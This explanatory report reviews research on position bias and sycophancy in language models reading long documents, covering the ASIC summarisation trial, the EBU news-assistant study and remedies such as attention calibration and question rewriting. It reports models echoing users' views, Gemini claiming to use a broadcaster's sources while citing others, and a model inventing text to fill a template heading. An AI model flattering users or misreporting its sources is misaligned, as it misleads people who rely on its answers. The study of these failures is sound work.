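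Reading more counter-evidence did not always improve accuracy. When instructed to search for it, MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence more often but became less accurate. GLM-5 opened hardly any more, yet gained 30.1 points, more than it had lost from the wrong guess. The instruction may therefore have improved how GLM-5 handled evidence in general, not only its resistance to the user. Xiao and Yu did not test this by giving the instructions without a guess, and they describe these experiments as exploratory.

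### Choosing a test that could refute a guess

An instruction to search for opposing evidence resembles an old way of helping people solve the 2-4-6 puzzle, in which they propose number triples to discover a hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues began each of their games with a triple that fitted the hidden rule and three others. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed a new triple and learned whether that triple fitted the hidden rule.

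In the study, a proposed triple was "incompatible" if it broke the model's current guess. If the guess is "all even numbers", for example, 3-5-7 is incompatible, and learning that it fits the hidden rule would refute the guess. The study measured bias by dividing the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones, so a low ratio means that the model mostly tests triples that would confirm its guess. Qwen3-32B with reasoning had a ratio of 0.14, or about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones, and found the rule in 41 per cent of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and found it in 73 per cent.

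Models with higher ratios generally did better, but the ratio is an imperfect measure of good testing. When Qwen3-14B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 23 to 34 per cent although its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. A test that fits the guess can also refute it if the guess is too broad. For example, if the guess is "all even numbers" and the real rule is "multiples of four", testing the triple 2-6-10 will show that the guess is wrong.

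Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two remedies from research on people. In "Think-in-Opposites", they tell the model to reverse one property of its last triple. In "Dual-Goal", they ask it for two rules at once, one for triples labelled DAX and one for all the others, labelled MED, so that a triple outside the original rule becomes an example of the MED rule instead of a failure.

According to the abstract, such instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent. Those figures match the averages for the six models that reasoned before answering. For the five that did not, the published results average 19 per cent without the instructions, 25 per cent with Think-in-Opposites and 13 per cent with Dual-Goal. Models seem to need room to reason about the instructions to benefit from them.

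The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on its own replies to Think-in-Opposites prompts, so that it would test its guesses this way without being told to. The training also improved its results on hard mathematics problems. When the researchers told the model that an answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times, it solved 60 per cent of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33 per cent before training. The larger Qwen3-32B improved less, and its gain could be due to chance.

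These games involve no user or documents, so they show only how models test their own hypotheses. The official could run the equivalent of an incompatible test by asking a question whose answer in the evaluation would be different if the scheme had worked, such as "Which pupils improved more than the comparison group?"

### Do the two biases strengthen each other?

A model could miss the page-70 result because of the result's position or because of the user's view, and either effect might make the other worse. *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (2026), by Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps, examines these tendencies together in short prompts. The researchers found that open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Olmo and Llama families tended to reinforce premises in the user's query, to favour the first or most prominent items in a prompt, and to change their conclusions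 depending on whether the wording was positive or negative. Finding all three tendencies in the same models does not establish that one increases another.

Results from a separate experiment by Xiao and Yu suggest that the order of documents can sway a model even when its user's view doesn't. They kept the same three documents on the first page of search results but swapped the order of two, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers by 26.0 points in Claude Opus 5, which a user's wrong guess had not misled. The rise was 45.5 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 in MiniMax M2.5.

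Opus 5 mostly erred by not reading far enough. When the wrong document came first, it opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but did so in 43 per cent of the others. When the researchers put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. The comparison is loose, because models in the search version had to find the evidence themselves with only three searches or document openings. But it suggests that order caused errors by changing what the models chose to read.

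A user's wrong guess also had its effect partly by changing which documents models retrieved and opened, so the two biases could compound when an assistant can read only a few documents. A slanted search might rank the favourable chapter lower, making the assistant less likely to open it. Xiao and Yu used different collections and limits for the two experiments, so they did not test this.

Xie and colleagues tested position together with one kind of confirmation bias, a model's tendency to favour what it learned in training. They gave models one passage supporting the answer they had learned and one contradicting it, in both orders. GPT-4 kept its answer about equally often either way, in 60.9 per cent of cases when the supporting passage came first and 62.7 per cent when it came second. Llama2-7B kept its answer in 33.3 per cent of cases in the first order and 82.8 per cent in the second,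 so it mostly followed whichever passage came last, even when that passage contradicted what it had learned.

Ni's experiment comes closest to testing position and a stated view together. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B questions that it otherwise almost never missed, and added a note to each prompt in which a session organiser, a professor or another participant named a wrong option. Moving a note without an argument from after the answer options to before the question lowered the error rate by 7.8 points. When the note included a persuasive but false argument, the same move raised the error rate by 27.3 points. The effect of position therefore differed by about 35 points between the two kinds of note. In a second set of prompts with independent wording, the difference was 27.5 points.

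*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a consistent result for bare claims. Moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end made all five models tested defer to it more, though one did so by only 2.6 points. If the official's assistant behaves similarly, "I think the tutoring scheme failed" would do more harm after the evaluation than before it, but a reasoned case for failure would do more harm coming first.

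That prediction extrapolates far, from prompts of a few hundred words to an evaluation of 60,000 tokens. The claims also came from other people rather than the user, and the experiments changed the position of the opinion, while the official's problem concerns the position of the evidence. *Prompt Design at Scale* measures sycophancy in single documents of different lengths and formats but does not report where the evidence appears. No published study of long documents seems to vary both the position of the evidence and the user's stated view.

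### A joint test on the tutoring evaluation

Such a study would need at least four versions of the official's conversation with the model. The experimenter would put the favourable result either in the middle of the evaluation or at the end, and open the conversation with either a neutral message about the scheme or "I think the tutoring scheme failed". The request for the findings would stay the same, and the experimenter would count how many replies mention the favourable result. The figures in this table are invented.

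| Position of the favourable result | No stated view | Hostile view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| End | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

(70 − 55) − (90 − 85) = 10 points

This pattern can arise even if the two biases have no special connection. The hostile view raises the omission rate from 30 to 45 per cent when the result is in the middle, and from 10 to 15 per cent when it is at the end. A remark that made omission 1.5 times as likely at either position would produce these figures. The interaction in percentage points still matters to the official, who wants to know how often the result will be omitted, but a researcher looking for a shared cause should report the effect both in percentage points and as a ratio.

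The experimenter must also decide how many times to run each version. With n runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the 15-point gap in the middle, 50 runs per version give:

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 50] ≈ 0.096

The standard error is about 10 points, so the gap is only 1.6 times the standard error. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experimenter would detect the gap only about one time in three, so a null result would be weak evidence against it. With 400 runs per version, the standard error falls to about 3 points and the experimenter would almost always detect the gap.

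The interaction is harder to detect because it combines the errors of all four rates. Even with 400 runs per version, its standard error is about 4 points, and the experimenter would detect a 10-point interaction only about two times in three. Detecting it four times in five would take about 530 runs per version. At 60,000 tokens a run, the four versions would require about 127 million input tokens.

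All those runs would still concern one evaluation, and the result might depend on how page 70 is worded. A better design would spread the runs over dozens of reports. Replies about the same report also tend to resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. This is another reason to add reports before adding runs.

Two more versions would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the official would say that the scheme worked. In the other, the message would attribute the hostile view to an unnamed third party, as Atwell and colleagues do. If the hostile view lowered the rate by 15 points whether it was attributed to the user or to the third party, the assistant would be responding to the opinion regardless of who held it.

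## What did the newsroom and government tests of 2024 and 2025 find?

The newsroom and government tests of 2024 and 2025 found serious errors in a large share of ordinary tasks. In a trial for Australia's corporate regulator, a model's summaries earned 47 per cent of the available points, while staff summaries earned 81 per cent. In a study of news questions, journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of assistants' answers. None of these tests moved a passage within a document or reversed a user's view, so they measure how often the output was poor but give only hints about whether position or wording caused the problems.

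### Summaries for a corporate regulator

In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) to test whether a model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The task was close to the tutoring official's, since a public servant needed the main points of long documents by other people. ASIC described the trial in an answer to two senators, which their committee received on 5 July 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*.

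The model was Llama2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Liu and colleagues found position effects in the same model family, Llama-2.

Ten ASIC staff and a language model summarized the same submissions from similar prompts, according to a press account quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five reviewers scored both sets of summaries for coherence, length, and how well they identified recommendations, references to ASIC and references to regulation. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports totals of 61 points out of 75 for the staff and 35 for the model. The reviewers were not told that a model had written some of the summaries, although three said afterwards that they had suspected it.

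The staff did better on every criterion and every submission. Their lead was especially large in finding references to ASIC in a long document. That gap could reflect where the references appeared, but it could equally reflect the document's length or the difficulty of the task, which ASIC's report calls notoriously hard.

The reviewers' comments quoted in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at summarising* include several complaints about emphasis. One reviewer had expected a summary to cover the submission's 11 key points. Another noticed that the model missed much of the commentary about ASIC, including a passage on page 4 under the heading "corporate regulator". A third objected to a summary that opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which was not the focus of the submission or the inquiry. The model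 also listed recommendations from an attachment as if they were the submission's own.

Either a strong position bias or poor judgment of importance could cause all these mistakes. The published comments rarely include the location of a missed point in the submission, and one page number is not enough to show a pattern. According to Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators’ Jobs Easier, For Now*, ASIC considered the model's limited grasp of nuance and context one of its most significant problems.

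ASIC also pointed out that the trial covered one model and one kind of task, and that the team had only a week to improve the prompts. It has since discontinued the experiment, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*. The scores are weak evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 would perform. But unlike many later tests, the trial had people do the same task, so the model can be compared with a human standard, which was well short of full marks.

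### Clues in the trial's own output

ASIC made some of the output public in response to a freedom-of-information request. The release includes summaries of five submissions, from the Australia Institute, the law academic Kelli Larson, KPMG, the Australian Taxation Office and the Institute of Public Accountants. No label shows who or what wrote the summaries, but they match several of the complaints about the model. For example, a reviewer objected that one summary had wrongly treated legal professional privilege as a conflict of interest, and the tax office summary does this.

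The Australia Institute summary has a two-paragraph section called "References to ASIC", even though the model wrote in the second paragraph that the text never explicitly mentions ASIC and linked it only to ASIC's general role. A reviewer with a similar complaint noted that the human summarizer had just written that there were no references. The heading implied that there would be references to report, and the model produced text to fit it.

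This resembles a framing echo, although the assumption came from a template rather than anyone's opinion. If the official asked for a summary with a section called "Reasons for the failure", a model with the same tendency would fill in that section even if the evaluation had found no failure.

The release also contains raw answers about whether a submission mentions ASIC. Phrases in them such as "new context provided" and "refined answer" suggest that the software fed the model each document in pieces and asked it to revise its answer after each one. A long submission would not have fitted whole in Llama 2's context window of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly ten pages.

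The model gave inconsistent answers about what appears to be the same submission. One answer was "still no", another was "still yes", and a third changed to yes on the grounds that ASIC's responsibilities were relevant to the subject. One answer listed the references on pages 11, 12, 15 and 19, while another listed them only on page 28. The submission was also number 28, so the model may have used that as the page number.

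When a model reads a text in pieces, order can affect its summary in a different way from the lost-in-the-middle effect. The model receives only the latest piece and its own previous answer, never the whole text. An early mistake can remain because each revision starts from it, or a late piece can displace a sound earlier answer. To find out which happened more often, ASIC would have had to give the model the same pieces in a different order.

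The second problem may also appear in another set of outputs. Three unnamed models summarised a submission by the economist Allan Fels, apparently while ASIC was choosing a model for the trial. Fels argued that firms should separate auditing from consultancy. Model B's overall summary was entirely about wages and inflation. Model C gave the inquiry's correct title but named the author as "Dr. Plott" and described a discussion of school transport for children with autism. Yet both models reported material about auditing in other sections of their output.

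Model C cited the first few pages for the argument about auditing. If that is correct, the overall summaries gave too little weight to the opening and drew on later material, perhaps an attachment, which is the opposite of lead bias. But these models made errors in page references, so the location would need to be checked against the original file.

### Two rounds of questions about the news

The newsroom tests began with a BBC study published in February 2025. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and its journalists rated 362 answers. They found a significant issue in 51 per cent, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published that report on a larger study in October 2025.

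In the second study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the same four assistants a shared set of 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters used the free versions of the assistants in late May and early June 2025. They began each prompt with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible".

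Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a judgement that is not in the cited source. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81 per cent. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31 per cent of answers), followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and context (14 per cent).

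| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Without it, about 34 per cent of answers would have had a significant issue, and about 18 per cent would have had a significant sourcing issue. The four assistants had nearly equal rates of accuracy issues, between 18 and 22 per cent.

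Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other errors changed the tone of a source. A British union leader had said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had a significant problem with those quotations.

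The context rating comes closest to the official's problem. Journalists judged whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information and points of view to avoid being misled, so an answer could be entirely accurate and still fail. An answer that leaves out the favourable result on page 70 would fail in this way. Journalists can easily miss an omission, because they have to know what the answer should have included.

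Unlike the ASIC trial, the study included no human-written answers, so it could not measure how often a journalist working quickly from the same sources would have received a bad rating. It also tested products that have since changed, with Gemini running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT on GPT-4o, both well behind the models of late 2026.

### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC took part in both rounds, which allows a rough comparison over six months. The table shows the percentage of answers to the BBC with a significant issue.

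| Type of issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The second round had 237 answers. If the answers are independent, the 14-point fall in the first row is about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 6-point fall in accuracy problems is only 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance. This smaller fall came from Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

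The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round but free versions in the second, which may have hidden some progress. The questions changed too, and an easier set would have produced a fall even if the assistants had not improved. The EBU therefore treats the comparison as a sign of the general direction.

Results also varied between broadcasters. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 47 per cent of its answers to the BBC and 72 per cent of its answers overall. Differences in language, in the broadcasters' websites and in how strict their journalists were could all have contributed.

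### The request to use a broadcaster's own sources

The opening request in each prompt may have caused some of the errors the study counted. In 54 per cent of its answers, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check. It typically wrote "according to" the broadcaster, then linked to another organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent of answers. When Canada's CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini presented "key factors, according to CBC News" and listed five sources, none from CBC.

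The EBU suggests that Gemini was responding to the request in words only. If so, Gemini complied with the user by claiming to have done what the prompt asked. This is different from adopting the user's opinion, but it would similarly mislead a reader who had asked for trusted sources, because the answer looked the way they had hoped.

Perplexity sometimes applied the request too literally. Georgia's public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, and answered that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The request had narrowed the search, and Perplexity treated the lack of results as evidence that he had not. An official who told an assistant to rely on one chapter of the evaluation could get the same kind of answer about a result reported in another chapter.

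In other cases, assistants wrongly said that a broadcaster had published nothing on a subject. For example, Perplexity told Portugal's RTP that the broadcaster had no articles about why people hate Tesla, although it did.

People who ask an assistant about the news do not usually name a broadcaster, so the sourcing figure of 31 per cent may not apply to them. The broadcasters could have measured the effect of requesting their own sources by asking some of the questions without that request. The request matters less for the accuracy figure of 20 per cent, although limiting an assistant to certain sources could also make its answers more or less accurate.

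### Echoed questions and a rejected premise

The EBU's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into types. Section 7.1 covers answers that depend too much on how the user worded the question, including sycophantic answers. One example is "Is Trump starting a trade war?", which the EBU considers non-neutral. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada was that Trump had indeed started a major trade war, "targeting mainly Canada and Mexico". Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that he was starting or intensifying one, "mainly aimed at the European Union".

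Both assistants accepted the term "trade war", and each named the user's region as a main target. The EBU suggests that they inferred the user's nationality from the request to use a particular broadcaster's sources. But the example compares different assistants working in different languages. A search of Radio-Canada's website would also return mostly Canadian coverage, which could produce the same slant even if the assistant ignored who was asking. The slant would then come from the selection of evidence, and the remedy would be a broader search.

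Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and many other countries by then, so accepting the premise was not clearly a mistake either. The bigger problem may be that the answers were too confident. Spain's RTVE received a reply that Trump was "not only starting a trade war" but had already escalated it, and EBU criticises this reply as too certain. EBU's report attributes it to ChatGPT, but EBU's toolkit attributes it to Perplexity.

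The other example in section 7.1 is "Is climate change getting better?" The Dutch broadcaster NOS observed that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity seemed to adopt the framing of such a question instead of correcting it. The toolkit does not quote the answers, so readers cannot judge how closely they followed that framing.

The EBU warns that the study did not focus on leading questions and calls its examples "suggestive". The ratings are also inconclusive. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers to the trade war question had a significant issue, the highest share for any question, and the climate question ranked sixth with 38 per cent. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" ranked fifth with 40 per cent.

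Those three questions use loaded words, but they also call for interpretation, so they would be hard to answer well in any wording. The other three in the top six were about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, the American bombing of Yemen and the calculation of tariffs, and were hard because the facts were intricate or changing fast. Two of the questions with the fewest problems also made assumptions, one that Trump wanted to buy Greenland and the other that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Both assumptions were true, and only 16 per cent of the answers to each question had a significant issue.

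Assistants sometimes rejected even true premises. When RTP asked "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?", Gemini replied, "This is a misconception," and suggested that science fiction films, minor delays or misinformation might have confused the user. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Finland's Yle received a very similar reply.

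RTP asked Gemini about astronauts who had been stranded in the past, but Gemini answered, correctly, that none were stranded at that moment. Rejecting a true premise is the opposite error to echoing a false one. If the official asked "Why did attendance fall in the spring?", flatly denying that it fell would be no better than uncritically listing reasons.

### Getting at causes with the same questions

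These tests used real products and real documents, so their error rates are more realistic than those from most controlled experiments on order and wording. But a realistic test usually changes many things at once. In the trade war example, the assistant, the language, the recommended sources and the user's apparent nationality all differed between the two answers.

The broadcasters already hold some answers that could narrow this down. All 22 asked each assistant the trade war question, so a researcher could take only ChatGPT's answers and count how often they named the questioner's own region as the main target. A strong pattern would rule out differences between assistants as the explanation, but it wouldn't show whether ChatGPT was adapting to the user or just reporting what each broadcaster had covered.

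Separating those two explanations would take new prompts. A user could ask for Radio-Canada's sources while mentioning that they live in Belgium, then ask for VRT's sources while mentioning that they live in Canada. If the target named in the answer matched the sources, the search would be responsible, and if it matched the user's home, the assistant would be tailoring its answer. To test the effect of wording, the broadcasters would need to pair each loaded question with its opposite, such as "Is climate change getting worse?", and collect several answers to each. Even one answer per version would roughly double the 2,709 ratings if every question had a pair.

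ASIC's reviewers could have kept an equivalent record for summaries by listing each submission's main points with their page numbers and marking which ones the model included. If the missing points clustered in the middle, the reviewers would have reason to suspect that position affected the summary, although important points may also cluster at the ends of a document. They could have tested this directly by moving the page-4 passage about ASIC to the last page and asking for the summary again.

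## What reduces these two biases, and at what cost?

Rewriting a user's opinion as a question reduces sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and adjusting a model's attention weights can help it find answers in the middle of its input. But researchers have tried most remedies only on short texts or small models, and some remedies do harm. In one experiment, an adjustment meant to stop a model from deferring to its users also made it less likely to agree that the Earth is round.

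### Correcting attention for position

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tried to correct position bias inside a model without retraining it. They first examined the wrong answers that Vicuna-7B, a small open model, gave when the tenth of 20 documents contained the right one. These wrong answers tended to resemble the first document, even after the researchers shuffled the order. Documents near either end also received more attention. In 74 per cent of the wrong answers, the document the answer most resembled was in the half that received more attention.

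A high attention weight does not prove that a model used a passage, so the researchers changed the weights to see whether the answers improved. Their method, attention calibration, treats the attention a document receives as a sum:

attention(document, position) = relevance(document) + bias(position) + noise

One method estimates position bias by putting the same dummy document in each position and measuring how much attention it receives there. It then subtracts that amount from the attention that the real document in the same position receives. While the model writes its answer, the method redistributes attention so that documents with higher corrected scores receive more, keeping the total the same.

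In an invented example, the first document receives a weight of 0.050, and a dummy document in the same position receives 0.045. The tenth document receives 0.030, and the dummy receives 0.010 there. The first document has the higher uncorrected weight, but subtracting the dummy's weights gives corrected scores of 0.005 for the first and 0.020 for the tenth.

The subtraction made it much easier to find the right document from the attention weights. When that document was in the middle of the 20, it was among the three with the highest uncorrected attention 21 per cent of the time, little better than the 15 per cent expected from picking three at random. With corrected attention, it was among the top three 68 per cent of the time. The weights therefore contained useful information about relevance, but the effect of position hid it.

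Redistributing attention raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the answer was in the middle. The researchers tested two small models on two sets of questions, with 10 or 20 documents, and accuracy improved in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The method needs extra passes through the model, and more of them as the number of documents grows. It also needs access to the attention weights, which the official doesn't have when using a commercial assistant. Hsieh and colleagues warn that some tasks may benefit from position bias. Reading an evaluation that opens with an executive summary is a likely example.

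A simpler approach is to move the most relevant documents to the start or end of the input. This also helped, and combining it with calibration worked best, but it depends on ranking the documents correctly. A search for evidence of failure might rank the favourable chapter last. Repeating the task at the end of the input, as Zhang and colleagues did with maths problems, also requires knowing which passage to repeat.

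### Training a model with pause markers

Begin, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension*, tried to reduce position bias through training. They joined essays into long texts, added a pause marker after every paragraph and hid a sentence in each text. They then trained two small Llama models to retrieve the hidden sentence. They intended the markers to divide the text into sections that the models would process more evenly, and attention did rise sharply at several markers.

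The researchers scored retrieval from 1 to 10 on inputs of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Pause-tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 10.6 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 3.6 per cent.

Most of the smaller model's gain came from inputs of 32,000 tokens, where pause-tuning raised its score from 3.75 to 6.29. Without that result, the average gain would be about 2.5 per cent. Before pause-tuning, the model had scored higher at 64,000 tokens than at 32,000, so 3.75 may have been unusually low. At 128,000 tokens, pause-tuning lowered the smaller model's score from 5.15 to 4.56. The larger model improved mainly on the longest inputs, and its score at 64,000 tokens rose from 7.89 to 9.16.

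It is also unclear whether pause-tuning reduces position bias. The main results average over 15 hiding places, so a higher score could come from better retrieval at every position. To check whether the markers were necessary, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on long texts without markers. That model scored 5.6 at 1,000 tokens, while the original scored 10. The training evidently damaged the model, so it is a poor comparison.

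Adding the markers without training made little difference. GPT-4o Mini gained about 2 per cent, and results for the small Llama models were mixed. Begin and colleagues note that they tested only retrieval and trained only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 already retrieve a specified item almost perfectly, so a remedy would now have to improve how models choose what to include in an answer.

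### Giving each part of a document equal space

Someone without access to a model's weights can control how much of a summary each part of a document gets. Alessa and colleagues tested this by having models write separate summaries of each third, all about the same length. This was one of their 18 remedies, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checking.

The table shows the first preprint's results for Llama-3-8B on product reviews. Coverage is the summary's average similarity to the three thirds of the review. The primacy score is the percentage of summaries that were clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle third.

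| Remedy | Coverage | Primacy score | Summaries that changed the sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Equal space for each third | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Mirostat | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffled sentences | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Fewer negative words | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Instruction to cover every part | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

Equal space gave the best coverage, which makes its higher primacy score less worrying. The summaries became more similar to every part of the review. Similarity to the middle rose from 0.837 to 0.904, and similarity to the first third rose slightly more, from 0.855 to 0.925. The primacy score can therefore rise even when a summary represents the middle better.

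Each of the 15 remedies for summaries was tried on three models and two collections of texts, and the primacy score was worse than the original in 89 of the 90 cases. The exception was Phi-3-mini on product reviews with Mirostat, a method that continually adjusts how predictable the model's next word is. The score fell from 5.4 to 4.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Such a uniform result is suspicious because the remedies had little in common, ranging from a short instruction to interventions at every word. Perhaps the summaries became longer, or the baseline runs used different settings.

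Shuffling the sentences also casts doubt on the score, which is defined as comparing each summary with thirds of the original text. After shuffling, sentences from the original first third could appear anywhere in the input, so the model could not favour them because of their position. If the comparison did use the original order, the 11.5 per cent for shuffled reviews must reflect something else, such as more general content at the start of reviews. The figure for unshuffled reviews was lower, at 7.0 per cent.

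How well the remedies preserved sentiment depended on the model. All 15 made Phi-3-mini's summaries of product reviews change the sentiment less often, lowering the rate from 34.5 per cent to as little as 22.5 per cent, but all 15 made Llama-3.2-3B's summaries of the same reviews change it more often. For Llama-3-8B, the best method was to make negative words less likely. This lowered the rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and it would be a risky way to summarise an evaluation that is critical for good reason.

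In the UC San Diego study, no remedy worked in every case. Equal space could still help the official, because summarizing each chapter separately ensures that none is left out entirely. The page-70 result could still be missing from its chapter's summary, however. Minor chapters would also take up as much space as important ones, and the summaries may distort the original tone. With equal space, the share of Llama-3-8B's interview summaries that changed the sentiment rose from 21.9 to 26.6 per cent.

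### Asking instead of telling

The simplest way for users to keep their view from influencing a model's answer is to leave it out of the prompt. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions with statements of the same claim. They used 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten statements that asserted or denied the claim with varying certainty, in the first or third person.

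GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. Two models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15, based on five features including flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored higher by 24 per cent of the scale. "I am convinced" produced slightly more sycophancy than "I believe", and both produced much more than a plain statement. Most replies were mildly sycophantic, with a median score of 1.

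The researchers then tested whether turning a statement into a question would help. In one version, the model rewrote the user's statement as a question and answered it. In another, a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question. For comparison, they told the model to answer "without being sycophantic".

Their statistical model gives each condition an estimate, with lower numbers meaning less sycophancy. The difference between two estimates can be converted into odds. For the separate rewriter, the odds of a reply scoring above any given level were multiplied by:

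e^(−0.55 − 1.13) = e^(−1.68) ≈ 0.19

| Condition | Estimate | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | 1 |
| Told not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Same model rewrites the statement as a question | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Separate model rewrites the statement as a question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The separate rewriter probably worked best because the answering model never received the user's opinion. When one model did both the rewriting and the answering, the opinion was still in its input. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic, so attributing an opinion to someone else is a poor substitute for removing it.

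Questions may do better partly because of the scoring, since a grader can hardly find excessive agreement in a reply to someone who has not expressed a view. The remedies would have the same problem if the graders saw the rewritten question and not the original statement. A better measure would be whether the model's answer changed when the user's view was reversed. The researchers had the material for this, with statements on both sides of every question, but their main results average the two sides.

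The topics also had no clear right answers. Dubois and colleagues say the effect on factual accuracy still needs testing, and they warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change a user's meaning or remove reassurance the user needed. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Ask Don't Tell*, nevertheless recommends that developers add a rewriting instruction and that users ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X.

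For document analysis, an open question such as "What does the evaluation find about the tutoring scheme's effects?" is probably safer than a yes-or-no question such as "Did the scheme fail?" The yes-or-no question still mentions a possible answer, and in Kim and colleagues' tests, mentioning a wrong answer could lower accuracy.

### When the user is right

A remedy over-corrects if it makes a model withhold agreement even when the user is right. A test in which users are always wrong cannot detect this, because a model that rejected everything its users believed would pass. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tested both sides of 25 topics, ranging from cats and dogs to the shape of the Earth. Most of the experiments used one small model, Llama-3-8B.

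The main prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to give its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis". On seven topics, such as tea versus coffee, the model agreed with each of two opposite opinions more than 60 per cent of the time. Its average agreement on these topics was 93 per cent with this prompt, 5 per cent with a neutral prompt and 2 per cent with a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment.

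Buchan singled out the seven topics on which the model had agreed with both sides, so these figures don't describe its behaviour in general. Six of the topics were matters of opinion. On scientific and historical facts, the model agreed with fewer than 6 per cent of false statements, even as a casual friend.

The neutral prompt also left out the friend, the request for a genuine opinion and the words "I think", and any of these changes could have affected the answer. With the neutral and expert prompts, the model usually declined to endorse either side. That is reasonable for tea and coffee, but it would be unhelpful if an evaluation clearly supported one conclusion.

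Buchan then tried steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. Buchan subtracted the model's average state before agreeing from its average state before disagreeing, and added the difference to the model's state as it answered.

Steering cut agreement on the seven topics to 9 per cent at the highest strength that still produced coherent text. Agreement with true statements, such as that vaccines do not cause autism, also fell, to 72 per cent. A test using only false statements would have missed this loss, because the model hardly ever agreed with those even without steering.

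Steering did more damage under the neutral prompt, where there was little sycophancy left to remove. At half the strength, it reduced agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 per cent, compared with a drop of 3 per cent under the casual prompt.

A rough calculation shows what this would mean for factual questions. Suppose that the model agreed with 6 per cent of false statements under the neutral prompt, and that steering eliminated all of that agreement. If q is the proportion of users who are right, the benefit equals the harm when:

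6(1 − q) = 30q

q = 1/6

Steering would then do more harm than good unless at least five in six users were wrong.

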